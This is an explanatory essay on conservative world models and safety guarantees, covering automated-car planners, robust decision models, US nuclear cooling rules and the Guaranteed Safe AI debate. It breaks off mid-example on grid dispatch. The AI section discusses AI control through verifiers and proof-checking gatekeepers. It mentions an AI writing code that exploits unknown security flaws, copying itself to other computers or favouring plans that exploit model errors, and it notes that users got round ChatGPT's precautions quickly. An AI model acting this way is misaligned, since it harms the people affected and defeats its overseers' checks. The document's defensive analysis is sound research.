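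Nyberg and colleagues ran three versions of the planner, with and without a stationary car behind the crest. The first considered only visible traffic, stayed close to the target speed and could not stop in time for the car. The second added a safety filter that checked the same planner's choices against possible hidden traffic. The filter triggered emergency braking after two seconds, whether or not there was a car. If the road was empty, the planner then accelerated rapidly until the filter limited it again. The third version used the new method and slowed down in advance. It could stop for the hidden car, and the filter never had to intervene.

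The second and third versions are equally cautious about what might be behind the crest, and neither can cross it at 15 metres per second. But the new method includes the limit in the plan from the start, so the car doesn't reach the limit at full speed and avoids needless hard braking of the kind that led to the Zoox recall.

Nyberg and colleagues only outline their safety argument, which is the same kind of induction as for the checking loop. They assume that the car starts in a safe state, the reachable sets leave nothing out, the car perceives everything in view perfectly, and hidden traffic obeys the rules. In this test, hidden vehicles may be stationary or drive ahead at up to 20 metres per second, but never come towards the car. The experiment covers one road with two variants, so it illustrates how the method works but cannot show how often it would fail.

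### Learning how another driver behaves

Yang and colleagues combine contingency planning with bounds that the car learns as it drives. The program starts with a small set of accelerations for each nearby car. When it observes an acceleration outside that set, it enlarges the set to include it. It then uses the set to compute which positions the nearby car could reach.

The starting limits are about 0.2 metres per second squared along the road and 0.1 across it, which the researchers call a deliberate under-approximation. Their worst-case planner uses 3 in both directions. Over the four-second planning horizon, a limit of 0.2 lets a car end up to 1.6 metres from where its current speed would take it, while a limit of 3 allows 24 metres. A sideways limit of 0.1 allows only 0.8 metres, which is too little for a lane change, so the starting set excludes the event that the test is about.

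The test uses recorded motorway traffic. One car begins to change lanes, pauses, and then cuts across abruptly as the automated car approaches. Yang and colleagues tested eleven initial time gaps between the two cars, running each three times, for a total of 33 runs per planner.

| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Mean speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 27% | 0.3 m | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
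| Single prediction, older method | 18% | 0.4 m | 20.2 m/s | 3.8 m/s³ |
| Worst-case sets, with fallback plan | 0% | 6.5 m | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, no fallback plan | 0% | 5.6 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, with fallback plan | 0% | 1.5 m | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |

The planner that combined learned sets with a fallback plan was almost as fast as the planners that relied on a single prediction. Neither component achieved this alone. The planner with learned sets but no fallback plan was the slowest, though it also used a different optimisation method, which may partly explain why.

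Zero collisions in 33 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9 per cent, and all the runs were variations on a single scene. Yang and colleagues also simulated a junction, where the worst-case planner waited for all the traffic to clear, while theirs got through with at least 0.55 metres to spare. When they added occasional very large errors to the motorway planner's measurements, it still avoided collisions, but its mean speed fell to 14.6 metres per second.

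Yang and colleagues also prove a safety theorem, but it holds only if every other car stays inside its learned set and that set stays unchanged for longer than the planning horizon. A driver who suddenly cuts in breaks both conditions just when the guarantee matters most. The theorem also assumes that, beyond the horizon, no one behaves so badly that braking would fail to keep the car safe. It requires more flexible trajectory curves than the ones in the tests, though Yang and colleagues argue that the result carries over. The car stayed safe during the cut-in test, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would.

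Learned sets in this method only ever grow, so if a program started with the worst-case set to avoid the problem, the car would have to be as cautious as the worst-case planner for the whole drive. Learning makes the car less cautious only if the program starts with a smaller set, which is probably too small.

### Planning for the most likely manoeuvre

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, reduce caution by planning for only one of another vehicle's possible manoeuvres at a time. A tracker estimates the probability that the vehicle will go straight, turn left or turn right. The system forecasts a path for each option, with a spread that covers errors in tracking and in the car's own position. It then calculates the chance of a collision for the most likely option. If that exceeds 1 per cent,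 the system treats the area the other vehicle would sweep through as unsafe and restricts the car to a rectangle of its lane outside that area.

In one example, the tracker assigned a 79 per cent probability to the other vehicle going straight, with a 42 per cent chance of a collision, so the car had to yield.

The researchers simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. They compared their system with a planner that predicted the other vehicle would continue straight at constant speed, and with a chance-constrained planner, which limits the probability of a collision at each step.

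| Planner | Collisions | Reached the exit | Planning cycles with no solution | Average time to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 36% | 64% | 0% | 7.7 s |
| Chance-constrained | 10% | 58% | 14.2% | 11.9 s |
| Xu and colleagues | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11.9 s |

The times include only successful trials. In 32 of the 100 trials, the chance-constrained planner neither crashed nor reached the exit. Xu and colleagues say this happened because it repeatedly failed to find a solution, so a robot can freeze even when its planner doesn't use worst-case sets. Their own system reached the exit in every trial, but it took almost twice as long as it would have on an empty road.

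The planner always finds a solution because the rectangle is convex and contains the car's current position. This doesn't guarantee that the solution is safe. When the researchers replaced the tracker's estimate with a random guess, which was wrong two thirds of the time, the planner still found a solution in every cycle, but 29 per cent of the trials ended in a collision.

Ignoring the less likely manoeuvres is risky even when the tracker works. Suppose it gives a 55 per cent probability to a right turn that never crosses the car's path and 45 per cent to a left turn that does. The system plans for the right turn and may let the car use the whole lane. Xu and colleagues reply that when the probabilities are close, the tracker's position estimate also becomes less certain, which raises the calculated risk and shrinks the safe area. That makes the mistake less likely, but it doesn't cover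 the left turn as a set of all three manoeuvres would.

The safety of this system is therefore probabilistic. The complete system had no collisions in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent. Its safety depends on correct estimates of intention, realistic forecasts and accurate estimates of measurement error. Collisions rose to 9 per cent when the researchers replaced the forecasts with straight lines, and to 5 per cent when the system ignored errors in position.

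Four trials with small wheeled robots also produced no collisions. In one, the other robot zigzagged in a way that matched none of the three manoeuvres. The tracker's estimates kept switching, the safe area stayed small, and the automated robot waited until the other settled on a direction. This is an encouraging response to a situation outside the model, but it is only one run.

Xu and colleagues criticise set-based methods for combining every manoeuvre into one large region, which can make a vehicle freeze. But they compared their planner with two others, neither of which was set-based, so their trials don't show how much longer a car would take if it allowed for all three manoeuvres.

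## Combining sets with probabilities

The chance-constrained planner in Xu and colleagues' trials could accept a plan that might end in a collision, as long as the predicted probability at each step stayed below a limit. A planner that avoids a whole reachable set cannot accept such a plan. Other methods combine the two approaches, using probabilities where they can be estimated and sets or ranges elsewhere. US nuclear regulators have accepted a compromise of this kind since 1988 as an alternative to worst-case assumptions.

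### Chance constraints and the tails

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation to a value δ that the designer chooses:

P(the state is unsafe) ≤ δ

With a normal distribution, this becomes a safety margin. If the level in a tank varies normally around its target and the chance of an overflow at any moment must not exceed 0.001, the rim must be at least 3.1 standard deviations above the target.

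When δ is small, the margin depends on the tails of the distribution, where there is little data. The table gives the margin in standard deviations for a normal distribution, a heavier-tailed bell curve (Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation), and the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Allowed probability δ | Normal | Heavier tails | Worst distribution |
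|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 per cent | 2.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 per cent | 3.1 | 5.1 | 31.6 |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 29 | 1,000 |

The two bell curves require almost the same margin at 5 per cent, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference, but at one in a million the heavier-tailed curve requires six times the margin of the other. For the earlier water tank with independent disturbances, whose level has a standard deviation of 0.57 centimetres, the margins in the bottom row are 2.7 centimetres, 17 centimetres and 5.7 metres. Knowing that the valve's error never exceeds 0.5 is much more useful here, since that alone limits the deviation to 5 centimetres.

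A limit on the risk at each step can also allow a large risk over a whole journey. If a planner accepts a 1 per cent chance of collision at every step, the chance of a collision over 50 steps is 39 per cent if the steps are independent and could be up to 50 per cent if they are not.

### Judging a decision by its worst distribution

The last column of the table covers every distribution that fits two known facts. *Imprecise probability* generalises this idea by describing uncertainty with a set of distributions. A decision's expected result depends on the distribution, and a cautious planner judges each decision by its worst expected result across the set.

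Both kinds of model from the earlier sections are special cases. If the set contains only one distribution, the result is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it contains every distribution over the outcomes in W, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst outcome, so a plan is judged by its worst outcome, as it is with a set-valued model.

Suppose engineers know only that a machine's probability of failure per step is between 0.001 and 0.01. Over 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one failure is between

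1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A tenfold uncertainty about one step therefore leaves open whether the machine usually works or usually fails. Without independence, the probability of failure could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if failures tend to happen together, to 100 per cent, if they never coincide. But the range of 10 to 63 per cent still holds if the limits of 0.001 and 0.01 apply at each step whatever has happened before.

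Now suppose a second machine is known to fail with probability 0.005 per step, or 39 per cent over 100 steps. A planner that uses the worst distribution picks the second machine, because the first could have a 63 per cent chance of failing. A planner that gives equal weight to the two ends of the first machine's range calculates a 36 per cent chance of failure for it, and picks the first. That choice depends on the equal weights, for which the engineers have no evidence, but the worst-case planner rejects a machine that may well be better.

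Sets of distributions also help with LaValle's example of choosing between a cheque for 1,000 euros and one euro in cash. A planner that considers only the worst case takes the cash because the cheque might bounce. If the probability that it bounces is between 0 and 5 per cent, the cheque's lowest expected value is 950 euros, so a cautious planner that uses this range takes the cheque.

### Robust Markov decision processes

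A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model with a list of states and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. A *robust* MDP allows a set of probabilities P(s,a) for each state s and action a. The planner works backwards from the final step using

V(s) = highest over actions a of [ lowest over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

If V at the end is 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones, V(s) is the probability of staying safe that the planner can guarantee from s. As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the planner plays against an imaginary adversary, but this adversary picks probabilities instead of disturbances.

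The simplest version gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an action leads to one of three places, with these invented figures:

| Next state | Chance of staying safe from there | Lower limit | Upper limit | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Narrow aisle | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Collision | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

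The lower limits add up to 0.85. The adversary assigns the remaining 0.15 to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is therefore 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.90, or about 93 per cent. The most favourable assignment would give about 98 per cent.

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) showed in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* how to derive such intervals for a system with unknown equations. They divide the safe region into cells and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate, to noisy observations. They use the result to calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in one cell to another cell. The resulting model gives upper and lower limits on the probability of staying safe under every possible control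 strategy.

### Why a free adversary makes the planner more cautious

In these models the adversary usually makes a separate choice for each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines a set as *s-rectangular* if it is a product of one set per state:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × …

Any choice for one state can then occur together with any choice for another. This keeps the computation manageable, because an adversary that makes one choice per state has much the same task as a planner in an ordinary MDP. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) gives a new proof that the problem is NP-hard without such an assumption, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

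The drawback is that the adversary can combine probabilities that never occur together. Suppose a drone has to fly through two gaps in a steady wind, which may come from the east or the west. In a west wind, the chance of a crash is 1 per cent at the first gap and 9 per cent at the second. In an east wind, the figures are swapped. Either way, the total risk of a crash is 9.9 per cent. A rectangular set also includes the case where the risk is 9 per cent at both gaps, for a total of 17.2 per cent, as if the wind turned round halfway. A planner with a limit of 15 per cent would therefore reject the route, even though the risk is below that limit in either wind.

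Letting the adversary vary its choice adds caution when the worst value in one state is favourable in another. It adds none in the machine example, where a failure probability of 0.01 is the worst choice at every step, so an adversary limited to one choice for all 100 steps would do just as much damage. It also adds none in the tank example, where the worst disturbance is a valve that stays stuck.

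Some researchers restrict the adversary without making the problem intractable. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes models in which the probabilities are related across some states but not others. Another approach, *r-rectangularity*, builds the probabilities for all states from a few shared factors, and the adversary chooses each factor once. This was less conservative than an s-rectangular set in the tests reported in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). Ignoring uncertainty altogether can be risky. In the same tests, a policy designed for the nominal probabilities performed significantly worse after only small deviations from them.

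### Learning with sets of distributions

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a mathematical theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this way of deciding to an agent that learns. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to several complete models of the world, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. That assumption rarely holds, because the world is more complicated than any model the agent can store.

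An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis could specify how often drivers stop at red lights but nothing about pedestrians. The agent evaluates each policy by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the best such result.

Learning from observations is harder with sets than with a single distribution. If the agent updates each distribution separately and then finds the new worst case, it may abandon a plan that was the best before the observation, even though that plan had already accounted for the observation. In the theory, the agent avoids this by also keeping track of how the plan would have performed if the agent had observed something else.

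### When the model itself may be wrong

A proof that uses any of these models applies to the real system only while the model is right. In their proposal for AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by accepting guarantees relative to a set or distribution of world models. Engineers can also quantify their uncertainty about the model and include it in the guarantee.

Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy is safe whenever the model is right, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, whatever has happened before. The policy is then safe for T steps with probability at least

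0.9999ᵀ

That is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000. A controller that acts ten times a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. For a 99 per cent guarantee over 10,000 steps, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in a million.

These figures are lower limits, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. If a car brakes harder than its model allows, the model is wrong but the car still stops before the wall.

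The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 0.0001 is only the average error rate per step. At one extreme, every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, and the proof guarantees nothing over a whole run. At the other, all the errors occur in one run out of 10,000, and the remaining 99.99 per cent have none. Many real errors are closer to the second case. For example, a model that overestimates how well worn brakes work is wrong every time the car brakes hard, but a longer drive does not make the brakes more likely to have been worn at the start.

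It therefore makes sense to count a persistent uncertainty only once. Jackson and colleagues use a theorem that bounds the fitted function's error everywhere in a region at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. But their method counts the chance that this bound is wrong at every transition, so the guaranteed probability falls with each step even though the unknown function never changes. The theorem also requires limits on the measurement noise and on how irregular the function can be. If engineers set those limits too low, the stated δ is wrong.

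### An industry that changed its method

In a loss-of-coolant accident at a nuclear power plant, a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes from the reactor. The fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay, so emergency pumps must cool it before the metal tubes around it, the *cladding*, get too hot. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limit the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Plant operators must consider a range of breaks, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe.

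From 1974, operators had to use a list of bounding assumptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, for example, required them to assume that the reactor had been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power or more, and to add 20 per cent to a standard estimate of the decay heat. The operator runs a simulation with these pessimistic inputs and relies on the answer being pessimistic too. This is worst-case reasoning, but it does not produce a reachable set.

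Kessler and Fader (1977) compared this method with a realistic calculation for a reactor from the manufacturer Combustion Engineering. They set the peak power density so that the Appendix K calculation gave about 2,200°F. At the same power density, the realistic calculation gave a result 980°F lower. However, the realistic calculation assumed all the active safety systems worked and had no confidence level, so the 980°F difference includes much more than unnecessary caution.

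By 1988, years of experiments had shown that the temperatures calculated under Appendix K were far too high, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the rule (Federal Register, 1988). Operators could use a realistic model if they estimated its uncertainty and showed "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile adequate. It kept Appendix K as an option because it considered both methods safe enough and not every plant would benefit from a new analysis.

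One member of the public objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that these conservatisms had served the public well in 1974, when it was very uncertain how the cooling systems would perform, but that keeping them could use up resources that would improve safety more elsewhere. It also argued that a large break was so improbable that the choice of method had little effect on public risk.

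The 95 per cent criterion applies only after a pipe has broken, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. If a large break happens once in 100,000 years of operation (an invented figure), a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the temperature limit means exceeding it once in two million years. A car meets pedestrians every day, so a 5 per cent chance of failure per encounter would be intolerable.

### Why 59 runs are enough

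The usual "95/95" standard requires engineers to have 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible results are below a stated temperature. They run the simulation n times, choosing new random values for the uncertain inputs each time, and report the highest temperature.

Each run has a 95 per cent chance of giving a result below the true 95th percentile. The highest result is too low only if all n runs are below it, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The requirement is therefore

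1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The left side is 0.949 with 58 runs and 0.952 with 59. The formula is the same as the earlier high-confidence coverage formula for a model with one fitted parameter. The number of runs needed is the same for five uncertain inputs as for fifty, but it rises quickly with the required percentile. The table in *Uncertainties in Predictions by Thermal-Hydraulic Codes* (Petruzzi and D'Auria, 2010) gives 299 runs for the 99th percentile. A one-in-a-million event would require about three million runs.

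Petruzzi and D'Auria also describe a check by the Korean institute KAERI, which simulated a test in an experimental reactor 3,500 times. The 95th percentile of the first temperature peak was 900°C. Across 58 groups of 59 runs, the highest result in each group ranged from about 897 to 1,087°C. None was significantly below the 95th percentile, although about three should have been by chance. But two engineers who follow the same procedure could report temperatures almost 200°C apart.

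The estimate therefore tends to be cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, ran a test with a normal distribution. Their estimate from 59 runs was 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile is 1.6. More runs reduce this overestimate. When KAERI used the second-highest result from groups of 93 runs, which also meets the 95/95 criterion, the results varied by only 120 degrees.

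A more serious weakness is that the 59 runs sample the simulator rather than the reactor, using input ranges that engineers chose. A simulation can have around 100,000 inputs. Engineers vary a few dozen of them, using judgement to decide which ones and by how much. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, concludes that these ranges affect the result much more than the number of runs does. If the ranges leave out an important error, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong percentile.

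### Conservative in name

Pessimistic assumptions can also hide an unsound part of a model, so anyone who relaxes them has to find that part first. One heat-transfer formula accepted under Appendix K turned out to overestimate cooling under some conditions, which could make the calculated temperature too low. The NRC removed the formula from the list but let existing models keep it, because their other assumptions were cautious enough to compensate. A model could no longer use the formula if later changes lowered its calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

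Glaeser gives an example from Germany, where operators could combine a realistic simulator with pessimistic inputs. For one large reactor, this method gave a peak temperature at least as high as the peak in the 95/95 analysis. But at other times during the accident, its temperatures fell below the 95/95 limit because the pessimistic inputs did not account for all the errors in the simulator's equations.

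The analysis of a Bulgarian reactor, Kozloduy 3, is more worrying. Petruzzi and D'Auria describe two "conservative" calculations. One used inputs the regulator had previously accepted, and the other used less pessimistic inputs so that the result would meet the temperature limit. The second result fell within the uncertainty range of a realistic calculation, which showed that its inputs weren't pessimistic enough. The realistic calculation met the limit even with its uncertainty included, so the plant could have made its case without adjusting the assumptions to fit.

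### What happened to the margin

*Comparison of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty and Appendix K LBLOCA Analyses* (Nissley, 2000), a presentation to the NRC by the manufacturer Westinghouse, gives results for a plant under the newer method. The table lists them beside the two from 1977.

| Calculation | Highest cladding temperature | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix K, 1977 | About 2,200°F (1,204°C) | About 0 |
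| Realistic, without uncertainty, 1977 | About 1,220°F (660°C) | 980°F |
| Realistic, 50th percentile, 2000 | 1,562°F (850°C) | 638°F |
| Realistic, 95th percentile, 2000 | 1,892°F (1,033°C) | 308°F |

The two pairs come from different plants, and Nissley gave no Appendix K temperature for the second plant, so the table doesn't show how much the 1988 rule gained. But the last two rows show that including the uncertainty took up about half the apparent margin. Nissley also noted that realistic calculations from the 1980s often gave only about 1,000°F because they left out equipment failures and uncertainties that a safety analysis has to include.

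Operators used much of the released margin to get more out of their reactors. The NRC had expected power increases of up to about 5 per cent, with savings of 18 to 127 million dollars per plant. Glaeser reports that many utilities applied to raise their power. Others wanted more freedom in arranging the fuel. Westinghouse had several times been unable to justify the local power levels it wanted using Appendix K, and it turned to the realistic method for one of the plants affected.

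The NRC acknowledged that a plant running at higher power would have less margin below 2,200°F, but considered the added risk negligible. It also expected some safety benefits. With more freedom to arrange the fuel, operators could expose the reactor vessel to fewer neutrons, which lowers the risk that it cracks when cold water enters.

The change was gradual. In 2000, the NRC reported that most evaluations still followed Appendix K, though the agency was relaxing the appendix's fixed assumption of 102 per cent power. According to Westinghouse (2024), dozens of operating units have adopted the company's latest realistic method. Both Appendix K and realistic methods remained legal in July 2026.

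*Large break LOCA uncertainty evaluation and comparison with conservative calculation* (2004), from the German reactor safety organisation GRS, found that switching methods released additional margin in the US but not in countries that already allowed realistic simulators with pessimistic inputs. German operators were applying to raise their reactors' power, which brought their results closer to the limits. A committee advising the German government on reactor safety therefore recommended that they assess the uncertainty in their calculations, which the licensing rules had not required.

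## Conservative world models for advanced AI

The nuclear rules concern one kind of accident in a machine that engineers have studied for decades. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal would require a comparable safety case for AI systems that write software, run infrastructure or talk to the public. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to prove that those systems are safe, as aircraft makers already do. They argue that tests can't prove this, because testers may fail to trigger a dangerous behaviour. Users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

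Under this proposal, the verifier only has to show that the AI system's outputs are acceptable according to the world model, without anyone having to understand how the system works inside. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the world model.

### Six levels of world model

The proposal's definition requires the model to cover every relevant future effect, but to over-approximate them only "if feasible". The definition also accepts a distribution over models and a bound on the probability of harm, so a developer could meet it with a purely probabilistic model.

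Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
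| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The learned models that predict a robot's camera images are at level 1. At levels 2 and 3, a developer who wants an over-approximation has to add sets to the probabilities. Only levels 4 and 5 are sound by construction.

Level 5 suits claims about a program's own output, for example that it never returns a number above 100. It can't support a claim like "the robot never hits anyone", because in some possible world a person runs into the robot faster than it can stop. One system can also combine levels by using a stronger model for its machinery than for the people around it.

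### Deriving a simple model from a detailed one

A level 4 model leaves out most physical detail but no possible outcome. Let f(x) be the set of detailed states that can follow the detailed state x. Let a translate detailed states into coarse ones, and let g give the coarse states that the simple model allows next. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for a sound abstraction with probabilities. Without them, it is

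a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)) for every x

In other words, taking a real step and then dropping the detail must never produce a state that the simple model rules out.

For example, in the earlier water tank, 90 per cent of the level's deviation from its target remains after each minute, and the valve adds or removes up to 0.5 centimetres. A simple model might record only which one-centimetre band the deviation is in. A deviation between 3 and 4 centimetres will be between 2.2 and 4.1 a minute later, so the model must allow the bands that start at 2, 3 and 4. Leaving out the band that starts at 4 would make the model unsound.

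From the band between 4 and 5 centimetres above the target, the level can only stay in that band or fall to the one below, and from any lower band it cannot rise above 5 centimetres. The simple model is therefore enough to prove that a level that starts less than 5 centimetres above the target stays below that limit, even though the model doesn't track the exact level.

Such models can be built from one another. An engineer could derive a model of a fluid from a model of its molecules, then a model of a pump from the fluid model. If each is a sound abstraction of the one before, the pump model is sound with respect to the molecular model, though each step may let in more trajectories that can't actually happen. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "very ambitious" and expect it to require an immense amount of computation. It also assumes that current physics is accurate wherever the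 system operates, so the specification must keep the system within conditions where that holds.

People are much harder to model than pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest modelling each person as having a set of possible behaviours. A behaviour in the set may be random, such as that of a driver who runs one red light in a thousand.

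This keeps the model readable but doesn't determine how large the set of plausible trajectories should be. If modellers derived the set from physics, it would contain everything a human body can do. For a pedestrian, that would mean a disc reaching across most of the road.

### Sound instead of exact

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification works on fully specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of them. One of his examples, which Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail.

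Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, which is much easier than being exact. Dickson argues that a proof about the world would also need detailed data on its initial conditions. Ammann replies that this is true of a model that predicts a single course of events, but that proving some quantity stays below a limit often doesn't require such detail.

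Ammann's most ambitious example is showing that a virus can't infect people. She argues that it is enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair lets the virus in. For each pair, a computer would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. This avoids having to predict how often an infected person will cough, which would take an impossible amount of measurement. However, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says her wider plan for using it is beyond current capabilities.

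This answers Dickson's point about precision. But the containment argument still depends on its first premise, that the real system stays inside the model's set, and no proof can establish that premise. In the virus example, the premise includes the claim that biologists have a complete list of the proteins on human cells.

Dickson's objection also applies to bridge design, where engineers rely on premises like this too. It matters more for AI because a capable system may search through many plans and, like any planner, favour those that look safe only because the model is wrong.

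Dickson also writes that most advocates expect proofs of "failure rates of 0%", but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that such an AI could exist only if accurate prediction is possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every way a plan could cause harm. Even if the AI can predict the world, its knowledge may be in a form that nobody can audit.

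### Inside and outside closed domains

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and working out whether each is real.

Hatfield-Dodds also wrote the "risible" reply under Ammann's post, dismissing the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important.

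His dismissal of over-approximations goes too far if it covers machinery. Sets predicted for traffic near Munich left a planner with a free path in nearly every situation, and a model of a car brake contained the measurements from two tests that weren't used to build it. But a brake has few relevant variables, and engineers can measure them. We can't infer much from either result about an AI with internet access, so the complaint about switching domains is fair.

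Ammann largely concedes the point about scope. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, but doesn't think it is promising for chatbots. She replies that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. That is a good reason to build such systems, but it leaves open what protects people from a general-purpose AI that works outside them.

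A guarantee holds only while the model does, and a monitor can sometimes detect when the model stops holding. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore mistaken when he says that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if there were really a guarantee.

His argument about DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, is stronger. As he understands a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, such machines would have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro, replying under Ammann's post, says they never proposed that. He says a biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the proof would only have to show that an AI can't make the machine produce anything else.

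If so, the proposal is far more practical than the version Hatfield-Dodds criticizes. The world model needs to describe a machine and the ways someone might tamper with it, but no biology. The drawbacks are that nobody can make a new sequence, even a harmless one, until the board approves it, and that the board can still make a mistake.

### Telling safe code from harmful code

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that caution can't replace predictive power. Suppose an AI writes programs, and a verifier has to block any that exploit a security flaw nobody has discovered yet. If the world model can't distinguish those programs from safe ones, the verifier has to block all of them. Greenblatt concludes that a useful model would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI.

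The argument follows from the definition of soundness. Let program A be safe and program B harmful, and suppose the model can't tell them apart, so that it predicts the same set of outcomes for both:

Real(B) ⊆ Model(B) = Model(A)

If the model is sound, Model(B) includes the harm that B causes. Model(A) therefore includes it too, so A fails the check. A designer can err on the side of blocking safe programs, but reducing both kinds of error requires more information about the programs.

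Joar Skalse, who led the Guaranteed Safe AI paper with Dalrymple, replies that the model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce, so it doesn't have to match the AI at everything. Engineers don't need a climate model to prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size. Similarly, a proof that an AI never copies itself to another computer might need only a modest model.

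Greenblatt answers that a safety variable can depend on almost anything else in the world, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting everything. If ordinary software tools can already check a property, he thinks a new world model would add little. Skalse's example of a world model that could add something is a detailed model of the human body. It could be used to check whether a new chemical is safe to swallow, but it doesn't exist yet.

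Who is right depends on how many routes lead from an action to the harm. A program can copy itself to another computer only through the machine's network connections and other outputs, which engineers can list. But a program that recommends investments can harm people through markets, politics and their own decisions, by more routes than anyone can list.

Requiring proofs can also avoid Greenblatt's dilemma for code. Omohundro proposes that the AI submit a proof with each solution and that a simple "gatekeeper" program check it. The verifier then doesn't have to work out which of two similar programs is harmful, because only the safe one can have a valid proof that, for example, it never writes outside its own memory. The gatekeeper still blocks safe programs that come without a proof. How much of a drawback this is depends on how hard such proofs are to find, which has changed a great deal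 since 2024.

### A power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, lists real-time power dispatch as a possible application. Power dispatch means deciding from moment to moment which generators and batteries supply the grid. Dalrymple looks for applications with a solid scientific basis, sufficiently detailed measurements and outcomes that don't depend mainly on small initial differences.

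On a grid that runs at 50 hertz, the frequency falls when supply drops below demand, and it must not fall too far. The heavy rotors of conventional generators slow this down, because they release stored energy as they lose speed. Stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so losing 2 per cent of the energy lowers the frequency by about 1 per cent. If the rotors store energy E and the grid suddenly loses power P, the frequency at first falls by about

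50 × P / 2E hertz per second

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the frequency must stay above 48.8 hertz, and batteries take up to two seconds to replace the lost power. The table gives the lowest frequency for two schedules an AI might propose. The second schedule shuts down some conventional generators to save fuel.

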